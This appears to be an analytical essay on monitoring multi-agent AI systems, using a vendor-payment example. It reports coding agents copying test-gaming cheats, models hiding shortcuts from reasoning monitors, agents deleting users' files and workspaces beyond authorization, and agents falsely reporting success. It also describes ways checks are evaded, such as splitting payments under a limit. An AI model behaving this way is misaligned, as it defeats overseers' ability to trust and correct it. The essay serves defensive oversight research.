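The high starting rate for gpt-5.6-luna probably comes from a sentence telling agents that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Of the single agents that read it, 30 of 68 cheated with no example to copy, compared with 4 of 68 team agents that had an empty file and weren't shown the sentence. An orchestrator that writes "your work is accepted once the tests pass" in every handoff could therefore cause some cheating before any subagent has seen another's work.

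Catching a cheat did not reliably stop it from spreading. In one experiment, an AI reviewer read the code and approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw the cheat (34%) cheated as well. That figure is hard to interpret because the starting rate of cheating varied so much with the instructions. In another experiment, which offers a better comparison, adding a note that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance lowered the cheating rate from 96% to 68%. Most agents still copied the cheat despite the note, perhaps because the code gave them a working method.

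Warnings helped more when they came early. After an honest agent named the faulty test and the rule in the team's chat, 20% of agents cheated if the record did not label the cheat, and 82% cheated if the record already listed it as accepted.

Vaid then built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent could read six neighbours' previous code, without labels, and one planted agent cheated in every round. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. The overall share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds. But on a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so the spread depended heavily on the task.

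These networks only partly resemble orchestrator trees, because they had no orchestrator and the agents were peers who could read each other's code. About 80% of the agents ran on gpt-5.6-luna, every task contained a faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. That may not hold for Claude models generally, since Vaid cites another study in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5.

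A subagent with a fresh context may be better protected against picking up cheating. When agents moved on to a new problem in the same conversation, 70% of those who had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those who had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% with an accepted cheat and 32% without. A handoff in a tree is more like those notes than like a continuing conversation. But coding teams that share a folder, such as the ones Srinivasan and colleagues studied, are much more like Vaid's teams, because their members can read one another's code.

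In such a team, the orchestrator might receive eight reports that all tests pass. A monitor with a subagent's transcript could find the special-purpose code and see when the subagent opened a teammate's file. The overseer would then probably have to reject the subagent's work and also remove the copied code from the shared folder. Vaid proposes testing whether removal stops the spread, but did not run the test.

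### What a transcript doesn't show

A transcript usually includes two kinds of evidence: tool calls, which the harness records, and reasoning, which the model writes as it works. The reasoning can be very useful. In *CoT Monitoring*, an OpenAI study, GPT-4o was much better at finding cheating by coding agents when it could read their reasoning than when it had only their actions and outputs. (A monitor's access to tool calls is more dependable, but a tool call rarely explains itself.)

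However, training can make models write less about what they are doing. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally reached the model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the figures from the accompanying safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (Google, 2026). Over the run, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

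An overseer who counted only the openly discussed shortcuts would have concluded that the model was improving. In a comparable run without the penalty, the model kept discussing shortcuts about as often as before, which supports Google's view that the penalty caused the model to discuss them less. The penalized run was small and not part of any production model. Its reasoning was still of some use at the end, when the model mentioned nearly two-thirds of its shortcuts.

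*Monitoring Monitorability*, also from OpenAI, lists possible causes other than penalties that may make reasoning harder to monitor. Developers may reward short reasoning, which encourages models to compress it. Larger models may need less reasoning, and new designs may not produce any.

This problem affects a monitor of the banking subagent less than a monitor of the bank-details subagent. The banking subagent has to make a tool call to release a payment, whatever it writes beforehand, while the bank-details subagent can trust an old letter without taking any particular action. The transcript would show that it opened the letter and a newer invoice, but if its reasoning doesn't mention the choice between them, the monitor has to notice that the two account numbers differ.

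### The cost of reading everything

*The Orchestrator's Tax* suggests that reading subagents' transcripts can use a lot of tokens. In the session it describes, two status checks each loaded a raw transcript into the orchestrator's context. When the developer later asked the orchestrator to criticize its own decisions, it ranked these checks as the session's largest use of tokens, above the duplicated work of four subagents. But the developer had no token count for individual calls, so that ranking is the orchestrator's opinion. It is better established that the transcripts were loaded into the context.

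Once a transcript is in the orchestrator's context, the model processes it again on every later turn. In an invented but plausible case, one status check adds 30,000 tokens that stay in context for another 50 turns. The model processes 1.5 million tokens as a result, although caching can make the repeats much cheaper. *The Orchestrator's Tax* treats distraction as a bigger problem than the token count, since irrelevant material makes it harder for the model to find what matters even when the context has plenty of room left. A separate monitor, which reads the transcript only once, avoids both problems.

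A human supervisor is limited by time. The same transcript is roughly 22,000 words, which would take about an hour and a half to read at 250 words a minute, and raw logs are slower to read than prose. In the developer's session, three of the subagents finished in about 12, 7 and 5½ minutes, so reading their transcripts could easily take ten times as long as the work did. Reading the transcripts of 300 subagents, the maximum Moonshot gives, would take about 450 hours.

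A monitoring model could read 300 such transcripts, but they total nine million tokens, so it would probably have to read them in parts. It could then miss the kind of violation that shows only when someone compares several transcripts. One remedy is to extract the handoffs, reports and consequential tool calls from each transcript and give them all to a single monitor.

*Transect* (2026) is a tool for this sort of reading. It divides a long transcript into phases, records each subagent's tool activity turn by turn, and collects assessments from several judge models. It shows a human reviewer excerpts and each subagent's full task text, with optional links to the original transcript, and leaves the final judgment to the reviewer. Its summary can omit things, as a subagent's report can, but the subagent doesn't write it, and the reviewer can check the original.

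Simple questions don't need a language model. As in *Software Delegation Contracts*, a script can compare what a subagent changed with what it was allowed to change. For this month's payments, the script would look in the banking subagent's transcript for a call that completes the batch and check whether the manager had approved it by then. The wrong account number takes more work to detect, because the evidence is in another subagent's transcript and looks like an ordinary lookup.

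## Checks at the point where tools are called

By the time a script finds an early payment in the banking subagent's transcript, the money has left. Premise 5 requires someone to act before irreversible harm. A payment is only text that a model has written until the harness executes the tool call, so the last chance to stop it is between the agent's request for the call and the harness's execution of it, a point called the tool boundary.

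Checking tool calls when they are made follows the principle of complete mediation, which Saltzer and Schroeder described in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). It requires a system to check every access to every object for authority. They also warned against reusing the result of an earlier check, because the authority may have changed since. In an agent tree, the principle means that software checks every consequential call before it runs, whichever agent makes it and whatever the handoff contained. If the check has its own copy of the manager's rule, enforcing the rule doesn't depend on agents passing it along accurately.

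Covering every call is difficult. Like OpenAI's tool guardrails, a check on the banking subagent's payment tool doesn't cover a payment the subagent makes by clicking through the bank's website. Claude Code had a similar gap. Many users had given it blanket permission to run shell commands or Python scripts, which can do almost anything a more specific tool can. With those permissions in place, auto mode's classifier would never receive the commands most able to cause damage, so Claude Code suspends them when auto mode starts. Anthropic says its list of such permissions is incomplete.

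### Four ways to stop a call

Fixed permissions are the simplest check. Someone decides before the run which calls the harness will execute, so the check doesn't depend on a model's judgment during the run. In a hierarchy of agents, this is often done through role-based tool filtering, which gives each subagent only the tools its job requires. For example, an invoice subagent that can only read files cannot make a payment, even if the orchestrator words its handoff badly.

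How well filtering tools by role works depends on how developers have divided up the tools. In MasDrift's vendor-payment task, drafting a batch and issuing the payments are separate tools, so a developer could give the banking subagent the first and withhold the second. If the subagent does everything through a browser, no list of tools can separate entering a payment from releasing it. Under the instruction "Pay nothing before I approve", filtering by role also can't block payments until the approval and then allow them, because the subagent's role stays the same. An easy solution in the payment example is to give no agent the tool that releases money and have the manager release it.

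A sandbox limits what a command can affect. *Inside the Codex sandbox* (Bolin, 2026) describes how OpenAI's coding agent runs commands under user-controlled limits on file and network access. Unlike a list of approved commands, a sandbox doesn't require anyone to work out in advance what a command will do. If the command tries to change a file outside the permitted folders, the attempt fails. But a sandbox that lets the banking subagent reach the bank's website cannot distinguish a draft from a payment either. Anthropic adds that sandboxes take a lot of maintenance because someone has to configure each new capability.

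A model-based classifier can make that distinction because it uses the call and some of its context to predict whether the user would want it, but it can be wrong. The remaining option is to pause the run and ask a person, who may know things that aren't in any transcript but may be busy.

Products combine these checks, and sometimes one depends on another. In Codex, an agent that reaches the edge of its sandbox can ask to act outside it. OpenAI explains that, with auto-review, a separate agent assesses the request based on the user's intent, the environment, the security policy and the likely impact. According to OpenAI's *Running Codex safely*, this reviewer can approve low-risk actions, and also high-risk ones if the user has authorized them clearly enough. By this description, removing the sandbox would also end these reviews, because the agent would no longer need to ask to act outside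 it.

### The July 2026 file deletions

On July 10, 2026, the day after OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models, technology investor Matt Shumer reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had deleted almost all the files on his Mac. According to the AI Incident Database's summary of his account, *Incident 1671* (2026), he had given Codex a cleanup task in Ultra, a mode with high autonomy. A subagent assigned to review the work got the value of the $HOME variable wrong and ran a command to permanently delete Shumer's home directory and everything in it. He stopped the process only after it had deleted a large part of his files.

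*OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data* (Ticong, 2026) includes two other developers' accounts of similar losses. Joey Kudish said that Sol finished his task correctly, then began a cleanup he had not requested. It passed a wrong or incomplete path to a subagent, which started deleting files from his home directory. He recovered them from backups. Bruno Lemos lost a production database, and a screenshot showed the model explaining that it "mistakenly ran destructive integration tests".

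On July 16, Thibault Sottiaux, the engineering lead for Codex, gave OpenAI's explanation for the deleted files (quoted in Willison, 2026). OpenAI had investigated "a handful of reports". The deletions most commonly happened when users had turned on full access mode and were running Codex without its sandbox or auto-review. The model tried to point $HOME to a temporary folder, and then mistakenly deleted $HOME itself.

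$HOME holds the address of the user's home folder. If an agent wants to run a program without touching the user's real settings, it can point $HOME to an empty folder, let the program write there, and then delete the folder. But the change may apply only to the command or session in which the agent made it. If the agent runs the deletion outside it, $HOME is the real home folder again, and the deletion would target that folder. Sottiaux's statement does not go into this much detail, but this is a likely way for the mistake to happen. The text of the deletion command could be identical in the harmless and disastrous cases, so a person or model reading it would also have to know the current value of $HOME to tell them apart. A sandbox would not need that information, because it acts on the folder that the command actually tries to delete.

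The evidence that subagents were involved comes from the affected users. Shumer and Kudish each described one, but the long extracts from Sottiaux's statement in Slashdot's *OpenAI Acknowledges GPT-5.6 May Accidentally Delete Files, Calls It 'Honest Mistake'* (2026) mention none. Xu and colleagues open their MasDrift paper with Shumer's case and write that OpenAI traced the deletion to an agent with file access that the user's request had never authorized. That goes further than OpenAI did. Sottiaux's statement, as quoted, concerns a mode that users had turned on, and Shumer acknowledged using it. None of these accounts describes a handoff that dropped a prohibition. The deletions are therefore a good example of a failure of premise 5, but not of constraint loss.

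If the users' accounts are right, an overseer who approved delegations might have noticed the wrong path in Kudish's handoff. Such approval would have helped Shumer less, because his subagent seems to have made the mistake itself, after the task was delegated. Shumer was watching closely enough to intervene and still lost most of his files.

A sandbox that allowed changes only in the project folder would have protected both home directories, whichever agent issued the command. Vaughan (2026) claims in *The Agentic Blast Radius* that none of the reported deletions happened behind Codex's sandbox or approval settings. OpenAI is more cautious, saying only "most commonly". The sandbox might also have protected Lemos's database, but only if its network limits had blocked the connection.

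OpenAI had seen Sol overstep before releasing it. Ticong reports that OpenAI's safety report on the model, called a system card, warned that Sol could be too persistent and assume that it may do anything not explicitly prohibited. In one internal case, a user approved the removal of three named virtual machines. The agent couldn't find them, so it picked three others, stopped their active processes and force-deleted their workspaces. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access* adds that instructions to be especially persistent make this behavior worse. Orchestrators should therefore be careful about telling subagents to finish a job no matter what.

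After the deletions, Sottiaux said that OpenAI would change the instructions Codex gives the model, guide more users toward safer permission modes and add safeguards to the harness. Two secondhand summaries describe what followed. Renascence's *OpenAI Fixes Codex Bug That Deleted User Files Without Consent* (2026), from August, reports that Codex now verifies the target of any deletion command before running it. Daily News' *OpenAI Mitigates Codex File Deletion Issue Caused by GPT-5.6 Models* lists stronger automatic checks on risky deletions, an instruction not to reuse system variables such as $HOME, and further safety training. If both summaries are accurate, OpenAI changed the model's behavior and added a check that doesn't depend on how the model behaves.

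Companies can also take the choice away from individual users. *Running Codex safely* includes a configuration that rules out full access by allowing only a read-only mode and a mode that limits changes to the workspace. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* reports a similar loss with Anthropic's Claude, also after a mix-up over a variable.

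### How Claude Code's classifier decides

Claude Code's auto mode sends only some tool calls to its classifier. Tools that only read or search skip it, as do calls that match the user's remaining permission rules. Edits to files inside the project folder also skip it, because the user can review and undo them through version control. The classifier checks everything else, including shell commands, web requests, calls to outside services, delegations and changes to files elsewhere on the computer.

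Premise 5 is about irreversible harm, so it makes sense to check reversible calls less. But even a reversible edit can cause harm once another agent relies on it. If the bank-details subagent writes an outdated account number into a spreadsheet in the project folder, no check runs, and the banking subagent may use the number minutes later.

Anthropic tried other combinations of inputs for the classifier before settling on the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Adding the agent's prose and the results of its calls made the classifier worse at recognizing overeager actions, in which an agent that is trying to help does something the user hasn't authorized. The version without the user's messages missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it also blocked things the user had plainly requested.

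The classifier decides in two stages. It first gives a yes-or-no answer on whether to block the call, under instructions to block when in doubt. If the answer is no, the call runs. If the answer is yes, the classifier gets the same material again and reasons through the case before deciding. Anthropic tested both stages on three sets of actions, with the classifier running on Claude Sonnet 4.6.

| Test set | Error measured | First stage alone | Both stages |
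|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic staff | Harmless calls blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | Dangerous calls allowed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | Dangerous calls allowed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

On the real calls, the second stage removes about 810 of 850 false alarms but lets through about five more of the 52 overeager actions. That may be a good trade for a programmer, who would soon turn off a tool that flagged one call in twelve. It is less attractive for the single call that releases forty payments, where a false alarm takes up a minute of the manager's time. Developers could reasonably skip the second stage for a few calls like that one.

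The 17% miss rate corresponds to about nine of the 52 actions, and with so few cases, its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 9% to 30%. Anthropic drew the cases from sessions in which an employee denied the action or someone flagged it afterwards, so the set leaves out overeager actions that nobody noticed. The classifier could be worse at catching those, since whatever made them hard for people to notice might also make them hard for a model to detect.

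In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified an action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as approved by the user. In one example, the user had said "Clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), and the agent force-pushed, overwriting the shared history of the code. In another, the user had approved a similar action earlier. The manager in the payment example could easily cause this kind of mistake. A message such as "Great, that list looks right" might refer only to the list of invoices, but it resembles an approval. Last month's approval could also be mistaken for approval of the current batch, which is the sort of remembered result that Saltzer and Schroeder warned about.

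Anthropic tried to fix these errors by rewording the classifier's instructions, but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. For payments, it may work better to stop inferring consent from conversation. If the manager approves each batch by pressing a button next to it, the check only has to confirm that the manager pressed it.

Anthropic designed auto mode for people who would otherwise have turned off permission prompts, and for tasks where approving each action isn't worth the trouble. For these users, stopping about five in six overeager actions is a large improvement. Anthropic also wrote that auto mode should not replace careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure. That advice matters more now that Claude Code starts new sessions in auto mode by default, because some of the people using the default would otherwise have read the prompts.

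### What a 93% approval rate means

Users approved 93% of Claude Code's manual approval prompts. Anthropic links this to approval fatigue, in which people see so many prompts that they stop reading them. That is plausible, but the figure alone doesn't prove it, because nearly all of a coding agent's calls are harmless and someone who read every prompt carefully might approve even more than 93%.

The share of harmful requests that users approve would be a more useful number, but Anthropic doesn't give it. Without it, we can't tell whether a classifier that misses 17% of overeager actions is better or worse than the people it replaces. The 52 test cases can't be used to make this comparison either, since some of them were included because an employee said no.

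Whether a prompt works probably depends on what it contains and how often it appears. A manager asked to approve running the "complete batch" tool has nothing to check, but a list of the forty payments that marks every account number changed since last month provides a reason to look, at least if it comes once a month rather than forty times a day. MasDrift's second contribution, a pair of defenses that check tool calls, is partly an attempt to ask people less often.

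### Checking every call against the original request

Xu and colleagues tested the two defenses on all eight of MasDrift's multi-agent arrangements. Both begin in the same way:

1. Before the agents start, a separate model reads the user's request and the name and description of every tool. It writes one rule per tool, r = ⟨t, s, z⟩, where t is the tool, s the scope in which agents may use it, and z the stage at which they may do so. The stage is "current request" if the user has already authorized the action, "post-approval" if the user has reserved it for later, and "never" if it is forbidden or has nothing to do with the task.
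2. When any agent requests a call, the defense compares the call's actual arguments with the scope. The result, ρ, is 0 for a match, 1 if it is uncertain and 2 for a mismatch. A model makes this comparison unless the answer is obvious.
3. The stage also becomes a number, ζ, which is 0 for "current request", 1 for "post-approval" and 2 for "never". The verdict on call c under policy P is then

M(c; P) = V with index max(ρ, ζ),

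where V₀ means allow, V₁ means ask the user and V₂ means deny. The stricter of the two numbers decides.

The model wrote 12 rules for the vendor-payment task. Its drafting rule lets agents prepare a batch of this week's checked payments immediately. The rule for issuing payments covers only that batch and takes effect only after approval. The calls below are invented, but the rules are the model's own.

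| Requested call | ρ | ζ | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft a batch of this week's checked payments | 0 | 0 | Allow |
| Draft a batch that includes an invoice with no date | 1 | 0 | Ask the user |
| Draft a batch of last month's payments | 2 | 0 | Deny |
| Issue the payments in the prepared batch | 0 | 1 | Ask the user |
| Search the company's policy manual | any | 2 | Deny |

Suppose the banking subagent was told to "complete the batch", with no mention of approval, and it requests the fourth call in the table. The call is within its scope, so ρ = 0, but the stage is "post-approval", so ζ = 1. The maximum is 1, so the harness has to ask the manager regardless of what the handoff contained.

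That is how the first defense, called Source, works throughout the tree. It keeps the policy outside the agents' messages and judges every call by the original version. The second, called Chain, sends the policy along with each handoff. A model narrows it for the new subtask without reading the user's request, and ordinary code makes sure that a scope can only shrink and a stage can only become stricter. If P₀ is the original policy and Pₖ the version after k handoffs, then

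Pₖ ⊑ … ⊑ P₁ ⊑ P₀,

where ⊑ means "permits no more than".

Chain filters tools by role while the system runs. This is appealing because an agent that only needs purchase orders loses the ability to make payments, and no handoff can restore it. In the experiments, however, Chain restricted tool access far too much. The table gives the range across the six model configurations.

| Measure | Source | Chain |
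|---|---|---|
| Required calls blocked | 0.4–3.5% | 7.1–54.5% |
| Change in tasks completed, in points | −4.5 to +1.1 | −36.3 to −5.0 |
| Tasks with an unauthorized action | 0.4–5.2% | 0–0.2% |
| Additional tokens | 6.6–19.3% | 16.2–42.0% |

Without either defense, unauthorized actions occurred in 0.6% to 12.5% of tasks. Chain reduced them the most, to nearly zero. But with Qwen, it also blocked more than half of the calls that the task required, which the rate of unauthorized actions doesn't measure.

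Narrowing a policy can block required calls because whoever narrows it has to predict what every agent further down will need. If a handoff for checking invoices disables the drafting tool, and a leaf agent two layers below has to draft the batch, no agent in between can restore the tool. Williamson's arithmetic for constraints also applies to permissions. If each handoff leaves a needed tool available 90% of the time, the tool is still available after three handoffs 73% of the time. The difficulty of prediction can't fully explain the blocked calls, though. Chain blocked 7.7% of required calls with Sol throughout and 7.1% with Nano throughout, but 51.7% when Sol led Nano, for no obvious reason.

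### If the user says no

The figures for Source come from runs without a user. Whenever the defense asked for confirmation, a program approved the call and the harness executed it. A real user would therefore have had the chance to refuse in most of the 0.4% to 5.2% of tasks with an unauthorized action. Xu and colleagues also went back through the completed runs and changed every approval to a refusal.

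| Models | No defense | Source, every request approved | Source, every request refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sol over Nano | 12.5% | 2.0% | 0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 9.5% | 5.1% | 0.02% |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 8.6% | 3.1% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7.2% | 5.2% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 5.2% | 2.0% | 0.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.6% | 0.4% | 0% |

Refusing everything lowered completion by at most 1.1 points in five of the configurations and by 5.8 points with Sol, which more often needed confirmation for required calls. The researchers edited the records without running the systems again, so the agents couldn't react to the refusals. An agent that could react might find another way to finish the permitted work. It might also try another way to make the payment, but Source would check that call too.

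The two right-hand columns show the results for a manager who approves everything and one who refuses everything. A manager who approved reserved calls as readily as Claude Code's users approve prompts would get results close to those for approving everything. But Source asks much less often than a system that requests permission for every command. It sought confirmation for 1.1% to 2.7% of calls, or about one or two in a run of 69 calls, the average for a three-level tree without defenses. It also intercepted at least 98% of attempted reserved calls, either by asking for confirmation or by denying them. A manager who gets two questions, one of them about the payment, has a good chance of reading both.

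Blocking calls cannot explain all of Source's benefit. Requests for confirmation stopped nothing when they were approved automatically, yet the rate of unauthorized actions when Sol led Nano still fell from 12.5% to 2.0%. The drop came from outright denials, fewer attempts at reserved calls, or both. Fewer attempts probably explain at least part of it, because the researchers also added text about the policy to the agents' prompts. Recorded constraint loss in the two Sol-led configurations fell from around 45% to about 1%. A harness that reminds every agent of the user's limits may therefore prevent many violations before any check has to stop them.

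These checks may disrupt ordinary work more than the completion figures show. MasDrift counts only the steps a task requires, not optional lookups. In the payment task, the policy forbids agents to search the policy manual or read team announcements. Either might explain why a supplier's payment is on hold, but an agent that couldn't read them would still get full marks.

Source also moves some supervision back to the top of the tree. A mistake in the policy that the model writes at the start affects every later check. But the payment policy has only 12 rules, and the manager could read them in a couple of minutes before any agent begins. That is far less work than approving the 14 downward handoffs in a three-level tree, and probably more effective, because the harness applies the rules to every call.

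### What still gets through

Checks on tool calls do little to catch wrong answers. When the banking subagent drafts a batch with an outdated account number, it uses the right tool for the right payments at the right stage, so Source would allow the call. Once the manager approved the batch, Source would also allow the payment, and the money would go to the wrong account. A rule could require the account number from the latest invoice, but enforcing it would mean reading the invoice, which would repeat the bank-details subagent's work.

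Some violations depend on what a call contains. In one MasDrift task, the user asked for an audit of a support queue and left any outside notice for later. The queue contained a social security number, a full card number and health information. Three agents still sent notices to an external compliance office. Two of them included the findings in the message, stating which ticket held which kind of sensitive data. The third sent only the draft report's identifier, but the draft contained the same findings. A check based only on the tool's name would treat the three calls alike. A check of the arguments could catch the first two, but catching the third would also require the contents of the draft. Source could have intercepted all three because the notice itself was forbidden. If the user had authorized a notice without the details, the check would have had to cover the contents.

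A series of permitted calls can also do harm. Suppose the manager changes the rule to require approval only for payments above $10,000. An agent that pays a $24,000 invoice in three parts of $8,000 defeats the purpose of the rule, though each payment is within the limit. In the formula above, M depends only on the current call and the policy, so it gives the same verdict on the third payment as on the first. The model that compares scopes receives no history either. Claude Code's classifier can do better because it reads the agent's earlier tool calls. For example, if an agent writes a script to a file and runs it later, the classifier evaluates the contents of the script. But if three subagents each made one of the payments, a classifier reading only one subagent's calls would miss the other two.

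Other constraints are hard to turn into rules. A manager might ask the agents to avoid upsetting an important supplier, or to use common sense about disputed invoices. A model could mark every related call as uncertain and send it to the manager, but if that happened forty times a month, the manager would probably start approving the calls without reading them.

People also leave out limits that seem obvious. Few users who ask for a cleanup, for example, add that the home directory shouldn't be deleted. Every MasDrift task states a boundary explicitly, so the benchmark doesn't test how Source would handle a request without one. A sandbox protects the home directory anyway, because its limits are set before the user types anything. A bank's portal has no such limits unless the company arranges them, for instance by giving the agents a login that can enter payments but not release them.

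## Combining checks: shared blind spots, false alarms and responsibility

An overseer who checks both tool calls and subagents' transcripts can catch more kinds of failure than one who checks only one of them. If either check could catch a failure, one may catch it when the other misses it, but this helps less if the two checks tend to miss the same things.

Suppose, with invented rates, that one check misses 20% of violations and another misses 30%, and that an alarm from either stops the run. If their misses are independent, both miss 0.2 × 0.3 = 6% of violations. If the second check misses everything that the first one misses, together they still miss 20%, and the second adds nothing. For a correlation ρ between their misses, the share that both miss is

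p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)) = 0.06 + 0.183ρ.

That comes to about 8% if ρ is 0.1 and 15% if ρ is 0.5.

### Why checks miss the same failures

Two checks that run on the same model can miss the same problems, since whatever confuses the model in one check will probably confuse it in the other. Checks that run on different models can also fail together if both models misread the user, for example by taking "Great, that list looks right" as approval of the payments.

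Missing context can be worse, because changing the model doesn't help. If the orchestrator and a separate reviewer both rely on a subagent's report that a payment is "awaiting approval", neither can detect that the subagent has already made it.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, which the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government, describes a similar problem in AI Village, a public experiment in which models from several companies share a chat and files. OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts. When o3 asked Claude Sonnet to look up the list, Sonnet created an empty file with a suitable name, and other agents took the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents spent four days searching for the list, although people repeatedly told them it didn't exist. Using models from different companies didn't prevent this, because they all had access to the same misleading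 file.

### How often language models make the same mistakes

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured correlated errors among nine language-model judges from seven model families. The judges read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was the one most of 100 people had chosen. All nine judges were wrong on 51 pairs, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. When the judges were unanimous, they were right only 90.9% of the time.

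A formula from survey statistics converts the average correlation ρ̄ between *n* judges' errors into an equivalent number of independent judges:

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ̄).

Kohli's nine judges had an average correlation of 0.391, so they were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise that number above 2.6. The whole panel was right on 72.0% of pairs, and the best single judge on 71.8%.

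People also disagreed about many of Kohli's sentence pairs, and the models tested are fairly old. But newer models have the same problem. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to pick the better of two responses. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but the average correlation between their errors was 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would.

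If two judges are each wrong on 8% of items and their errors are independent, both will be wrong on 0.64% of items. If they are both wrong 7.7 times as often as that, they are both wrong on about 5% of items. The second judge then catches only about three in eight of the first judge's errors, even though it is right on 92% of all items.

Choosing the second judge from another company may not help much. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more correlated between models from the same developer and between more accurate models. Among the frontier judges that Hossain and colleagues tested, however, the correlation was about the same within one company (0.40) as between companies (0.42). *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models shared errors even with a different type of judging model. It suggests several possible causes,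 including overly literal reading and similar training, but could not separate their effects.

The correlation between frontier judges and small open-weight ones was much lower, at 0.07. But the small judges were right only about 66% of the time, so a monitor that raised an alarm whenever one of them flagged a problem would often be wrong.

These studies gave every judge the same material, so they may overstate the overlap between checks in different places. A model that reads the orchestrator's handoffs and a fixed rule that blocks unapproved payments use different information and different methods. I expect combining them to reduce shared misses more than running the same check on models from two companies.

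### False alarms and human attention

An extra check usually brings extra false alarms. If a check wrongly flags a share *f* of harmless calls, and these mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in *n* calls is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

Claude Code's classifier blocked 0.4% of harmless calls in Anthropic's test. If it checked every call and kept that error rate, a run of 69 calls, the average for MasDrift's three-level trees, would have a 24% chance of at least one false alarm. A run of 4,000 calls, spread over hundreds of subagents, would have about 16 false alarms.

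Suppose four of those 4,000 calls are real violations. The table shows the results of applying the two invented checks from above, assuming each wrongly flags 0.4% of harmless calls and their errors are independent.

| When the overseer gets an alarm | Violations caught, out of 4 | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| The first check flags the call | 3.2 | 16 |
| Either check flags it | 3.8 | 32 |
| Both checks flag it | 2.2 | 0.1 |

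If either check can raise an alarm, only about one alarm in ten is real. Whether the second check helps then depends on the person who reads the alarms. Suppose a reviewer overlooks 10% of real violations when there are 16 false alarms, but 30% when there are 32. The reviewer would stop about 2.9 violations with one check and 2.6 with two, so the second check would make oversight worse.

Some evidence suggests that frequent requests have this effect. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review when they were short of time. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, users had turned on automatic approval, which people do to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt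 was uninformative, for instance because it gave a script's name but not what the script would do.

Experienced users may be changing how they supervise agents rather than stopping. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data showing that experienced Claude Code users turned on automatic approval more often, but also interrupted their agents more often.

One way to protect reviewers is to limit false alarms over a whole run instead of for each call. Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026), in *CURA*, built a monitor that does this for agents that operate a desktop computer. At each step *t*, it calculates a score Sₜ for how unusual the agent's behavior is, using signals such as the length of its output and phrases like "not working". It then updates a running total:

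Wₜ = max(0, Wₜ₋₁ + Sₜ − 0.5).

The monitor raises an alarm when the total reaches a threshold, so one slightly odd step does not trigger it. The researchers used successful runs to set a threshold that, with 95% confidence, would cause false alarms in at most 10% of such runs. In their test, 6.6% of successful runs caused an alarm. The monitor caught 42.3% of failed runs, with a median of 31 steps left.

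Even this limit applies to only one agent. An overseer who monitored 40 subagents separately, with a 6.6% false-alarm rate for each, would get an average of about 2.6 false alarms when nothing was wrong.

A stricter threshold reduces false alarms but misses more failures. *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) tested a monitor that detects when programming agents are stuck in loops. With a strict threshold, it raised no false alarms but caught only 11.3% of failures. With a looser one, it caught 85.2%, and about one alarm in seven was false. The looser setting may be fine for notifying a person, but automatically restarting the agent after every alarm would discard some good work.

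### Four failures in the payment example

The best combination of checks depends on which failures the overseer wants to catch. In the payment example, consider four:

- **Wrong invoice total:** the invoice subagent reads $1,400 as $14,000.
- **Dropped approval rule:** the orchestrator leaves the rule out of the handoff, and the banking subagent pays early.
- **Ignored approval rule:** the banking subagent receives the rule but pays early anyway.
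- **False report of success:** the bank's portal rejects three payments, but the banking subagent reports that it entered all forty.

The table shows where a check could catch each one, and when.

| Failure | Orchestrator's transcript | Subagent's transcript | Tool boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong invoice total | If the total looks odd, before approval | By comparison with the invoice, before approval | Only if the check also reads the invoice, when the subagent drafts the batch |
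| Dropped approval rule | By comparing the handoff with the request, before the subagent starts | Only if the monitor has the manager's request, often after payment | If the check has its own copy of the rule, before payment |
| Ignored approval rule | Only if the report reveals it, after payment | From the payment call, often after payment | If the check has its own copy of the rule, before payment |
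| False report of success | Only if another source contradicts it, after the report | From the portal's error messages, when the report arrives | No forbidden call to block |

The tool boundary is the most dependable place to check for early payments, and reading the handoff gives the overseer an earlier chance to fix a dropped rule. Catching the wrong total or the false report requires evidence from the subagent's transcript or an independent source, such as the invoice or the bank's list of payments. The manager could also catch the wrong total when approving the list, if it showed each amount next to its invoice.

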